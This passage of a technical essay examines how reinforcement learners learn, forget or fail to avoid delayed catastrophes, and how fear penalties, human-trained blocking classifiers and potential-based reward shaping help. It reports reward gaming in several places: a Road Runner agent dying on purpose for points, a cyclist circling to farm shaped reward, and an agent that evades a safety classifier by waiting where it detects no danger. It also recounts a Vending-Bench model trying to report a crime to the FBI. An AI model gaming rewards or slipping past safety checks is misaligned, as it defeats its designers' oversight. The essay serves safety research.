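target = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − λ F(s′)

Here λ (lambda) is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ of eligibility traces. When the episode ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The fear factor rises gradually from 0 at the start of training because this made training with large values more stable.

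In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a smaller radius, some runs survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its estimates were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which also penalised mildly dangerous states.

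The fear radius limits how long a delay the method can handle. In the corridor, a radius of 5 would penalise only the last few cells, but the choice comes 100 steps before the death. Penalising "take" directly would require a radius of about 100, which the designer would have to know in advance. Intrinsic fear is mainly a way to prevent relapse, and Lipton and colleagues tested it on dangers that the learner could still escape shortly beforehand.

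The penalty could in principle make the learner too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this, assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the fear model is accurate. If the best policy for the original reward is in the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, then the best policy under the penalty loses at most λ × ε in average reward per step:

loss ≤ λ × ε

If λ is 40 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With the same λ, an ε above 0.025 puts the bound above 1, the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore reassuring only for tasks in which good players keep well away from danger. In *Qbert*, the player spends about half the game at the edge of the board, so even a λ of 0.5 would allow a loss of 0.25 per step. A second theorem shows that errors in the fear model do less harm as the model gets more examples.

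The Atari results were mixed. Lipton and colleagues labelled every lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5.

| Game | Reward with intrinsic fear | Deaths with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | Higher | About the same |
| *Asteroids* | Higher | Fewer |
| *Freeway* | Rapid improvement, against zero without it | No clear comparison |

In *Seaquest*, the learner may have earned more reward by trading lives for points. In *Freeway*, the ordinary learner never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, so the result shows that the penalty sped up early learning. It is not evidence about relapse, because the ordinary learner had not yet learned anything it could forget.

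Intrinsic fear breaks the rule against inner rewards, and it requires someone to specify which events count as catastrophes. To follow the rule, a designer could drop the penalty but keep the permanent memory of danger, storing each death with all the steps that led to it. Lipton and colleagues' resampling test doesn't show whether that would work, because they describe resampling the catastrophic states, not all the steps leading to them.

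### A penalty larger than any possible return

If a learner forgets its deaths, a larger penalty may not help. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games, each with its own definition of a catastrophe:

- In *Pong*, the learner's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game.
- In *Space Invaders*, the learner shoots its own defensive barriers.
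- In *Road Runner*, the learner loses a life on the first level.

Without any penalty or supervision, learners caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. This is expected in *Pong*, which gives no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. Saunders and colleagues say that the other two games give an incentive to avoid their catastrophes, but that the learners never became good enough to learn to avoid them.

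*Road Runner* also lets a learner that hasn't mastered the harder second level gain by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where such a learner earns more points than on the second, though human players wouldn't settle for this.

Saunders and colleagues then added a penalty for catastrophes. In *Pong* and *Road Runner* they made it larger than the highest return a learner could achieve, so no reward could outweigh it. They couldn't do this in *Space Invaders*, where they clipped the rewards. A person also blocked every catastrophic action during the early part of training. The number of catastrophes fell sharply, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero.

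To find out why, they used a version of the *Pong* learner whose catastrophic actions were always blocked but still penalised, and counted how often it attempted them. The learner used A3C, a method that normally picks actions at random according to learned probabilities. They switched off the randomness and the learning separately.

| Random choice of actions | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
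| On | On | 0.012 |
| Off | On | 0.079 |
| On | Off | 0.003 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued made the rate higher. The rate fell only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, after the learner had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The learner could therefore have looked very safe or failed at once, depending on when it was tested.

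Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting is the likely cause, and the table fits that explanation well. They give the zero in its last row a standard error of 0, but N clean episodes only put an upper bound of about 3/N on the true rate. The standard error in the row above suggests roughly 3,000 episodes. If the last row had as many, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand.

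*Trial without Error* mainly proposes to keep blocking the agent's catastrophic actions. A person watches the agent for about four and a half hours, and then a classifier trained on that person's decisions takes over permanently. This prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and in *Road Runner* it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

An early version for *Road Runner* shows why a test has to be long. Deaths stayed low for 16 million frames, so a test stopped at 15 million would have looked like a success. Then the learner began to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to their level without blocking.

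As the learner improves, it also produces fewer examples of danger. At first, one observation in 166 was a catastrophic attempt, so the person could label the 120 examples that *Pong* needed in about four hours. Once the learner had improved, the rate was about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

### Whether newer learners still relapse

Both studies used learners that are now about ten years old. Recent work finds that forgetting still occurs, but most of those studies change the task during training. In Adventure Seeker, by contrast, deaths disappeared from the data because the learner had succeeded in avoiding them.

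Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three learners to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps per layout. PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates, and Drama, which trains inside a learned model of the world, both lost their skill at the first layout soon after the layout changed. Soft actor-critic, with a replay memory of a million steps, kept that skill until about step 1.25 million, by which point new steps had overwritten about half of the first layout's data.

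This timing closely matches Lipton and colleagues' explanation. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four layouts at random, all three learners did about as well as when they trained on each layout separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. The team also tried PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier layouts had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without EWC and by 76 with the best EWC settings.

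Forgetting also occurs when the task never changes. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network on ordinary Cart-Pole and measured how far its predictions shifted when it trained on data that those predictions had generated. Forgetting was worst with a small replay memory and lowest with one of intermediate size. A very large memory brought back some forgetting because it kept steps from outdated behaviour. These results suggest that enlarging the memory is not a complete answer, although the study measured changes in predictions rather than how often the pole fell, and it also found that a moderate amount of forgetting can help learning.

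*Endpoint Replay* reduces the storage needed for a long memory. It keeps a small store of recent steps and compresses older ones into connected jumps of ten steps, so that every state used in a target also gets its own updates. With a tenth of the usual storage, it matched or beat a full memory on average across 12 Atari games. A designer could presumably use the same method to make a million entries cover about ten million steps. That would delay the loss of the last death from memory but wouldn't prevent it.

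The method can also underestimate danger when death is a matter of chance, because for older experience it replaces the average outcome with an expectile, which gives good surprises more weight than bad ones. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 5 but kills one traveller in ten, with a penalty of 100. Its average value is −5, but its expectile is about +3.8 if good surprises have a weight of 0.9. Panahi and colleagues say that the method doesn't suit highly random environments.

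Other work suggests that a network may retain more than its behaviour shows. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that in classification tasks, a small replay memory preserves a network's internal features, but preserving its output layer takes a much larger one. If the same holds for reinforcement learners, a learner that has stopped avoiding pits might still distinguish them from solid ground while giving both the same value, and it might need only a few deaths to relearn to avoid them.

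A learner that has forgotten a danger can relearn it quickly only if its network can still adapt. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes how networks can lose the ability to adapt to new targets. This failure is different from forgetting, but the combination is especially bad, because a learner with both problems would need many deaths to learn the danger again.

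Learners trained with methods designed for safety can forget too. *Constrained policy optimisation*, a standard method, maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) reports that learners trained with it forgot more than learners trained with PPO and EWC, but that the PPO and EWC learners ignored safety to gain reward. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of methods on simulated robots that lose and regain limbs. With existing methods, learners generally failed to stay safe and remember earlier conditions at the same time, and the paper's proposed combinations solved only part of the problem.

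The simplest protection is to stop training the learner once it is good enough and use the frozen snapshot. This works as long as the environment stays the same. A learner that has to keep adapting needs repeated tests. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends rechecking a robot's safety estimates after each update or change in its surroundings, before it explores further.

### A test protocol

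A designer can check for lasting avoidance as follows:

1. Decide on the highest acceptable death rate before testing. The number of clean episodes needed is 3 divided by that rate.
2. After deaths have stopped, continue training for several times the length of the replay memory. With a memory of a million steps, that means at least three million more.
3. Save snapshots throughout. If a learner spends 1% of its training in a relapsed state, it takes about 300 snapshots at random times to have a 95% chance of catching it.
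4. Freeze each snapshot and test it with exploration off, from varied starting points, in episodes that last longer than the delay. Start some of them just before known fatal choices.
5. At each snapshot, also read off the learner's estimates for a fixed set of dangerous choices. This costs no deaths. In the corridor, an estimate for "take" that climbs from −35 towards 0 is an early warning.
6. Record reward as well as deaths, and include harmless situations that resemble the dangerous ones.

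The last step identifies learners that are safe only because they do nothing. In *Freeway*, a chicken that never steps onto the road avoids being hit but scores no points.

| Failure | What the snapshots show | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | The death rate stays high throughout | Whether avoiding death is optimal at the chosen gamma, and whether the penalty reaches the fatal choice |
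| Learned late | The death rate stays high for a long time, then falls and stays low | Whether the designer can afford that many deaths |
| Relapsed | The death rate falls, stays low and rises again | Whether the replay memory still contains any deaths |
| Does nothing | There are no deaths, but reward is no better than for refusing every risk | Whether the learner accepts harmless look-alikes |

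When deaths rise late in training, the change in reward helps explain why. If reward falls, the learner has probably forgotten something it had learned. If reward also rises, the learner has probably discovered that dying increases its reward, and replaying old deaths won't make it avoid dying again. In *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues saw several early spikes in deaths during which reward fell, and then a lasting rise in deaths when the learner found its new way to gain reward by dying.

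## Whether more capable learners find delayed penalties unaided

Most of the learners that relapsed, or never learned to stay alive, are small and old by the standards of 2026. A purist can therefore argue that they failed because they were weak, and that a capable enough learner would learn from the environment's own reward that the corridor leads to a penalty. This is probably the purist's best argument, since greater scale has removed many earlier limits in machine learning.

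"Capable" covers several abilities that help a learner avoid death in different ways. The learner may predict the world well enough to foresee that what it is about to do will kill it. It may have become cautious in other tasks. Or it may have read that lava kills, so it had information about the danger before it received any reward.

### Foreseeing a death with a learned model

A **world model** is a neural network that learns to predict what each action leads to. The learner can then practise using these predictions. In the corridor, this works much like replaying a stored death. It could prevent nearly all of one-step Q-learning's 835 deaths, but a learner that starts with no knowledge still has to die once.

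*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the best-known learner of this kind. Its world model predicts the next observation in compressed form, the next reward, and whether the episode continues. A second network, the critic, estimates the discounted return from each imagined state, and a third, the actor, learns to choose actions that lead to high returns. All three train on stored experience while the learner keeps playing.

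DreamerV3 imagines only 15 steps at a time, which is three quarters of a second in Minecraft, where it acts 20 times a second. A death one minute after its cause never appears in the same imagined sequence as the cause. Learning from imagined sequences reduces the number of real deaths needed, but the critic still has to pass the penalty back from one short sequence to the next, much as Q-values do. During play, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor without looking ahead.

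Longer imagined sequences are risky because errors compound. If a model predicts each step of the corridor correctly with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the sequence, only 37% of its imagined walks reach the death 100 steps later. At 0.999 per step, 90% do. *Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that slightly smooths a sandbar in a desert scene and predicts an oasis some steps later. A learner that trains on such sequences heads for places that don't exist, and could just as easily miss a real cliff.

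Wu and colleagues' remedy is to predict objects and the relations between them instead of whole images. In their Minecraft test, each learner got 5 million steps and started with the tools it needed. Only the new method obtained diamonds, and its prediction errors grew much more slowly than DreamerV3's. They measured how often learners found the target items, not how often learners died.

Hafner and colleagues also found direct evidence that bigger models help. They trained DreamerV3 in six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on a maze-like 3D task and on Crafter, a small survival game with hazards. The larger versions scored higher. They also needed less experience, as the purist predicts.

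### What DreamerV3 was paid for in Minecraft

Minecraft is a fair test of foresight because a player has to gather wood, stone and iron in the right order before mining a diamond, and can starve, drown, burn or be killed on the way. An episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps, which is half an hour.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that DreamerV3 found a diamond in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the other learners tested found any. DreamerV3 used no human play and no specially arranged sequence of easier tasks, although the game broke blocks faster than usual. However, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training, according to the 2023 preprint.

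The reward was +1 for each of 12 items leading up to the diamond, given once per episode. But the description of the learning environment also includes −0.01 for each heart of health lost and +0.01 for each heart restored. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* says that the team "did not investigate whether this is helpful".

DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 makes the penalty of 0.01 per lost heart significant, even though a milestone is worth 1. Losing all ten hearts carries an immediate penalty of 0.1, while a milestone one minute away is worth only 0.027 now. Whenever the next milestone is more than about 38 seconds away, that penalty outweighs its discounted value. A diamond five minutes away is worth less than a ten-millionth of a point, so it gives the learner almost no reason to stay alive.

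The health term also gives an early warning that the milestones alone wouldn't provide. A learner that loses two hearts to a zombie gets a small penalty immediately, long before the zombie kills it. DreamerV3 may have learned to survive without this warning, since death also prevents it from collecting further rewards, but no experiment shows that it did.

Later descriptions of the reward can easily omit the term for hearts. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which adds suggestions from a language model to a learner of this type, says that its Minecraft settings completely mirror DreamerV3's, but it describes the +1 for each milestone and leaves out the hearts. The milestone rewards are also an addition, which matters when the Minecraft result is cited as a success for reward with nothing added. Minecraft itself gives no reward for a plank or a furnace.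 The organisers of a research competition chose the milestones, and the DreamerV3 team gave them all the same value.

### Learning from other players' deaths

A world model can learn from recordings of other players instead of the agent's own mistakes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which never played Minecraft during training. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the actor then practised inside that model. The actor was rewarded for completing 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe, none of which concerned health.

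The tests compared Dreamer 4 with learners that only imitated the human players. All the agents below trained on the same recordings, and each played 1,000 hour-long test episodes.

| Agent | What it had learned beforehand | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | Nothing | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation with Gemma 3 | Text and images | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation with the world model | To predict video of the game | 16.9% | 0% |
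| Dreamer 4 | The same, plus practice for reward in imagination | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Reward clearly helped, most of all with the hardest items. But most of the rise from 0.6% to 29% depended on what the network had learned before it received any reward. Pretraining on text and images from far outside the game, as in Gemma 3, gave a large head start, and learning to predict video of the game gave a larger one. Dreamer 4 was also penalized for departing from the human behaviour it imitated, so any caution it had probably came largely from the people in the recordings.

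The team trained the actor to imitate only sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. They trained the model to predict what happens next using an even sample of all the footage, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model trained only on successful play may predict that things will turn out well. If the footage leaves out every player who fell into a pit, a learner can't find out from the model's predictions that the pit is dangerous.

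Another experiment tested how near the data have to be. Minecraft has an underworld called the Nether, full of lava. When Hafner and colleagues trained a model only on footage of the ordinary surface world, it predicted the Nether poorly. They then added video of the Nether, and of another region called the End, without any record of which keys the players had pressed. The model now reached 76% to 80% of the accuracy of one that had the key presses too, depending on the measure. (Both percentages count only the gain over a model that never saw any key presses.)

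So a learner can pick up a good deal about a dangerous place from video without going there. This mostly fits the restriction to the environment's own reward, since video adds nothing to the reward. However, the experiment measured how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, and a model can predict realistic images of lava but still be wrong about whether the player survives it.

Foresight of this sort can also fade once recent experience no longer contains the danger, as Drama's forgetting in the parking experiment suggests.

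### Skill carried over from other tasks

A person who has fallen down one staircase is careful on the next. If a learner could carry caution from one task to another in this way, it would need fewer deaths in each new task, and its caution would come entirely from reward.

The corridor example shows how much carry-over could achieve. Suppose a learner has been through 100 similar-looking corridors and died in three of them. It can reasonably estimate the danger in the next one at 3%, just above the 2.7% at which "take" stops being worthwhile. It should therefore leave, and it can do so the first time it sees the new corridor. This works only if the learner treats the new corridor as another of the same kind.

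Learners trained on a single game adapt poorly when that game changes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took agents that had trained on Atari games for 200 million frames and tested them on altered versions, most of them easier than the originals. For example, the cars stand still in one version of *Freeway*, and the deadly monkeys and coconuts are gone from one version of *Kangaroo*. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, the average score of every type of agent fell.

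The team also tested 128 people on 15 games. Each person practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People adapted far better than the agents.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can score well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. That shortcut failed when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. An agent might similarly learn to avoid a pit by relying on the colour of the wall beside it, and it would rarely die there until that colour changed.

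The drop varied between agents. IMPALA, which uses a larger network than most of the others, still averaged above the expert human level on the variations. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of the raw image had the smallest drop, about 20%, but this approach requires the designer to supply some knowledge about each game.

A purist can fairly object that an agent trained on one game has had no reason to learn anything general, and DeepMind's AdA (2023) is better evidence for the purist's view. AdA trained by reinforcement learning on a vast collection of generated 3D tasks. It could then adapt to new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people, using only its memory of earlier attempts and without changing its network. However, the task reset after each attempt, so AdA could fail and try again. Its training rewarded it for exploring early and using the results later,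 which is the wrong habit in a world where it may not get a second attempt.

### Knowledge from text

Language models are prepared differently, by training on text such as strategy guides, accident reports and game forums. Such a model can tell a user that lava kills without ever having encountered it. Three kinds of test bear on whether it acts on this knowledge.

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is harsh because death is permanent. A character who dies loses everything, and the next game takes place in a newly generated dungeon. Death is a trap for the character but not for the learner, which is reset as usual. Many deaths result from something the player did much earlier, such as eating bad food or wasting an escape item. At a 2021 competition, bots with hand-written knowledge of the game beat the learned agents by a wide margin, and no entrant came close to finishing the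 game.

BALROG, a set of games that Davide Paglieri and colleagues published in 2024, includes NetHack as a test for language models. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, achieved about 1.5% average progress. These models are several generations old, so their results don't show what current models can do. Some died from eating rotten food, although the same models correctly explained, when asked, that rotten food is dangerous. The models weren't training on the games, so they weren't learning from reward. Any caution they showed came from pretraining, and some didn't recognize that the danger they could describe applied to the food they were about to eat.

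ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing a model without the help of what it has read. It consists of small games with no instructions, so a system has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% among frontier models for the March 2026 release. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

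That steep rise in six months is some evidence for the purist's general optimism. A model's weights don't change during the test, so whatever it learns about a new game's dangers comes from reasoning about what has happened so far. The gap between the harnesses, for the same model on the same day, suggests that keeping track of earlier events matters a great deal, since a model can't learn from a death that is no longer in its context. The scores show that a capable system can learn a game's dangers quickly when it can retry a level after failing, but they don't separate deaths from other mistakes.

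Vending-Bench, introduced in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests a slower penalty. A language model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. If it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the business is bankrupt and the run ends. A model that did nothing would take about 260 days to fail, so the penalty for a bad habit can come very late.

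Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money in the original tests, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one human player. But its worst run ended below the starting $500. All the models had runs that went wrong, often because a model misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one run, the model treated the business as closed, and when the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up.

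Later models did far better. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished a revised version of the simulation, which lasts a simulated year, with about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in early 2026. The test didn't train these models on the simulation's bank balance, and a model can learn from text about business that bankruptcy is bad without going bankrupt itself. Avoiding bankruptcy therefore came from pretraining, and from reasoning well enough to apply that knowledge month after month. Earlier training with rewards on other tasks probably improved that reasoning, but the companies don't publish enough to say by how much.

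A designer can test whether a model relies on what it has read or learns from experience by changing a game's rules. In a game where water kills and lava is harmless, a model that relies on its reading will die in the water, while one that learns from experience will start walking through lava. Ordinary games can't reveal this difference because what people have written about them is mostly true.

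### The argument about the cliff

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said for years that a car trained by pure trial and error would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to. Human drivers avoid cliffs without ever having driven off one because they can predict what would happen.

His number is about right for one-step Q-learning, which needed hundreds of deaths to learn the corridor's single decision, and a real road involves many decisions. It is far too high for a learner with an accurate world model and a reset, because one fall may be enough. It is also too high for a learner that gets its model from watching others, which may not need to fall at all.

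In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 essay in The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov argues more broadly that learning from reward alone, which he calls "pure RL", makes little sense for most tasks we would want a machine to do. He imagines somebody who has never played any game trying to learn a board game knowing only which moves are legal. Instead of asking for the rules, as any sensible person would, this person keeps playing and just barely wins after thousands of losses.

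His main evidence is how much experience these programs needed. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, took a whole day and thousands of lifetimes of play to reach a rating that the weakest human player reaches almost immediately. OpenAI's agents for the video game *Dota 2* needed thousands of years of play. Losing did little harm in either case because a computer can easily simulate the games. AlphaGo Zero was also given the rules of Go.

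One argument for starting from scratch is that human knowledge may be wrong and may hold a learner back. Kurenkov replies that a program could begin with what people know about Go and still improve until it surpasses them. That seems right as long as later experience can correct the starting point, but experience can't correct a fixed penalty on "take".

Kurenkov wrote in the essay that no pure learner had mastered the Atari games that need memory and reasoning, but Agent57 did so two years later with the help of curiosity rewards. His complaint that these learners need too much experience has held up better, given how many frames Agent57 needed.

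Sutton and Silver favour experience over human knowledge, but they also want learners to predict the consequences of their actions. Sutton told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an agent needs a model of what its actions lead to, which is close to what LeCun says the car lacks. LeCun and Sutton disagree mostly about how the car should get that model. LeCun would have it learn much of the model by observation before it drives, while Sutton would have it learn by driving.

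For most skills this dispute is about efficiency, but it matters more for death because a learner's own experience and other people's experience cover different events. A learner's own experience can include near misses, small injuries and, if something resets it, past deaths. Other people's experience can also include permanent deaths. On this narrow point, LeCun and Kurenkov seem to have the better argument. Dreamer 4 also shows that learning from others doesn't require text or advice, since a learner can use recordings of what happened to someone else.

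### Pretrained models that learn from outcomes alone

A pretrained language model can be trained further with a very simple reward, and the results seem to support learning from reward alone. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first well-known case. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and practised mathematics, coding and similar problems. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. Nobody showed it worked solutions at this stage or scored its intermediate steps.

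R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own mistakes, although the reward had no term for either behavior. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1, the released model, on several thousand curated examples and also rewarded it for sticking to one language.

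But the model had already been pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of text. Pretraining matters because a model can learn from a reward for the final answer only after an attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing at least one success to reinforce. A network with random weights would face the same difficulty as the learner at the combination lock, but with a far longer combination. It would produce gibberish, and no realistic number of batches would contain a correct proof.

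Later studies differ on how much the reward then adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. This suggests that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and the trained model solved some that the original never did, however many attempts it was given.

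In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The 21-point gain can't have come from information in the rewards, because random rewards contain none. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

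Kurenkov uses "pure RL" to describe a learner that starts with no prior knowledge, whereas the purist position is about what the reward contains. R1-Zero comes close to the purist standard for rewards, but it started with a great deal of prior knowledge. Its success supports the claim that a plain reward can be enough, and equally supports Kurenkov's claim that starting from nothing is a poor idea.

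None of this involved a delayed death. A wrong answer in mathematics uses some of R1-Zero's computing time and doesn't affect the next problem. If we put a similar model in the corridor, it would probably avoid most deaths from the start because it had read about traps. Suppose it chooses "take" only once in 10,000 episodes. A training run of 1,000 episodes then has a 90% chance of containing no deaths. In that case, the finished model would have an excellent record but would have learned nothing about the corridor from the reward.

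### What greater capability leaves unchanged

Greater capability doesn't change the break-even delay. At DreamerV3's gamma of 0.997, that delay is about 1,533 steps in the corridor, or 77 seconds of Minecraft. If the death comes later than that, even a planner that foresees it perfectly should take the bait.

DreamerV3 did better than MuZero on Atari as a whole, with much less computing, but on *Skiing* Hafner and colleagues report a score of −29,965, about as bad as MuZero's and far worse than random play. At a gamma of 0.997, a skier who has missed five gates gets a higher discounted return by delaying the finish. Discounting may not be the whole explanation, since the deep Q-network did no better with a higher gamma. But the version of R2D2 that reached roughly human level could select a gamma as high as 0.9999, and making DreamerV3 larger would not have let it do the same.

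Capability can't supply missing information either. Two worlds might have the same history and contain corridors that look identical from the entrance, but one corridor kills after 100 steps and the other is harmless. A learner reaching the corridor for the first time has the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both, however intelligent it is. If it puts the risk below 2.7%, it will enter, and in one of the worlds it will die even though its reasoning was sound.

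A model that has read widely faces this situation less often, because people have described many ways to die. Its reading doesn't help with a hazard that is new, or one that the designer knows about but never wrote down where the model could read it.

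## Deciding whether to add a warning signal or other help

A designer often knows about a hazard that the learner cannot have read about. The designer can pass that knowledge on through the reward, or leave the reward alone and change something else, such as the world the learner practises in, the actions it may try or the people it can ask. Some changes to the reward alter which behaviour is best, while the mildest kind only helps the learner find the best behaviour sooner.

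### A warning that cancels out

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the environment's own to speed up learning. Careless shaping can lead the learner to pursue the added rewards instead of the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward when moving towards the goal and lost none when moving away.

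Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to payments that lack a particular form. In their method, the designer gives every state a **potential** Φ (phi), which can be any guess at how good the state is. Each step then pays, on top of the environment's reward:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Moving to a better state earns something, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

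[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ Φ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the learner did. The same is true starting from any later state, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, and the best action doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the result still holds if the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero.

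The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If the designer gives the dead state a potential of −40, every death lowers the return by 40 × γᵀ, which is an ordinary death penalty the designer didn't intend. If the dead state has a positive potential, perhaps because it lies near the goal, dying raises the return.

A designer who knows only that the 100-cell corridor is bad could give every cell in it a potential of −40 and every other state 0. The reward for "take" is then 1 + 0.99 × (−40), or −38.6. With alpha at 0.1, the estimate for "take" drops from 0 to about −3.9 on the learner's first step into the corridor. The learner dies on that trip because it can't turn back, but from the next episode on it leaves unless it explores. Without the potential, one-step Q-learning needed 835 deaths to learn to leave.

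The learner gets its 40 points back later. It receives 0.4 for each step along the corridor and 40 at the fatal step, along with the −100. "Take" is therefore still worth −35.6 in the long run. If the learner kept taking, these returned points would weaken the warning, but the learner would reach the real penalty before the warning wore off.

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the gain in terms of a *reward horizon*, the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value. Shaping should make that delay as short as possible. If the designer knew the correct values and used them as potentials, "take" would immediately give a reward of −35.6 and every later step would give exactly 0. RUDDER also moves the penalty to "take", but it has to learn where to put it from finished episodes.

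### Starting values, wrong warnings and distant deaths

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potentials. In the corridor, the designer could therefore set the estimate for every cell to −40 before training and give the learner only the environment's reward. On the first trip, the target for "take" would again be 1 + 0.99 × (−40).

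R-max starts with optimistic estimates and corrects them from experience. Adding rewards based on a potential amounts to starting with pessimistic estimates in some places. Anyone who accepts R-max as using only the environment's own reward should therefore accept a potential too, even though it looks like an addition to the reward. The proof applies to learners that store each estimate separately. A designer can't simply fill in a neural network's starting estimates, so the added rewards are often more practical there.

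A potential that depends only on the state marks the cells as bad but not the choice that leads to them, so the learner still died once. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action. The designer can then give the action "take" an initial value of −36, so the learner leaves in its first episode. A learner with no reset needs this version.

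A wrong warning does less lasting harm when it is given as a potential. In the corridor whose last step gives a reward of +2, a fixed warning of −2 permanently deterred the learner. With a potential of −40, the learner can still discover that "take" is worth +1.73, but it needs about 1,130 trips, which take more than 22,000 episodes at an exploration rate of 0.1. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state more generally that a terrible potential slows convergence and wastes exploration but does not change the best policy.

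The rewards that a potential adds cancel over an episode, so they don't help every learner. A learner that uses whole-episode returns gets only the total, after the added rewards have cancelled. A potential also doesn't change the break-even delay. With gamma at 0.99 and a corridor of 1,000 cells, taking the bait is optimal, so even a learner given a good warning will avoid the bait only at first, and after enough exploration will learn to take it and die.

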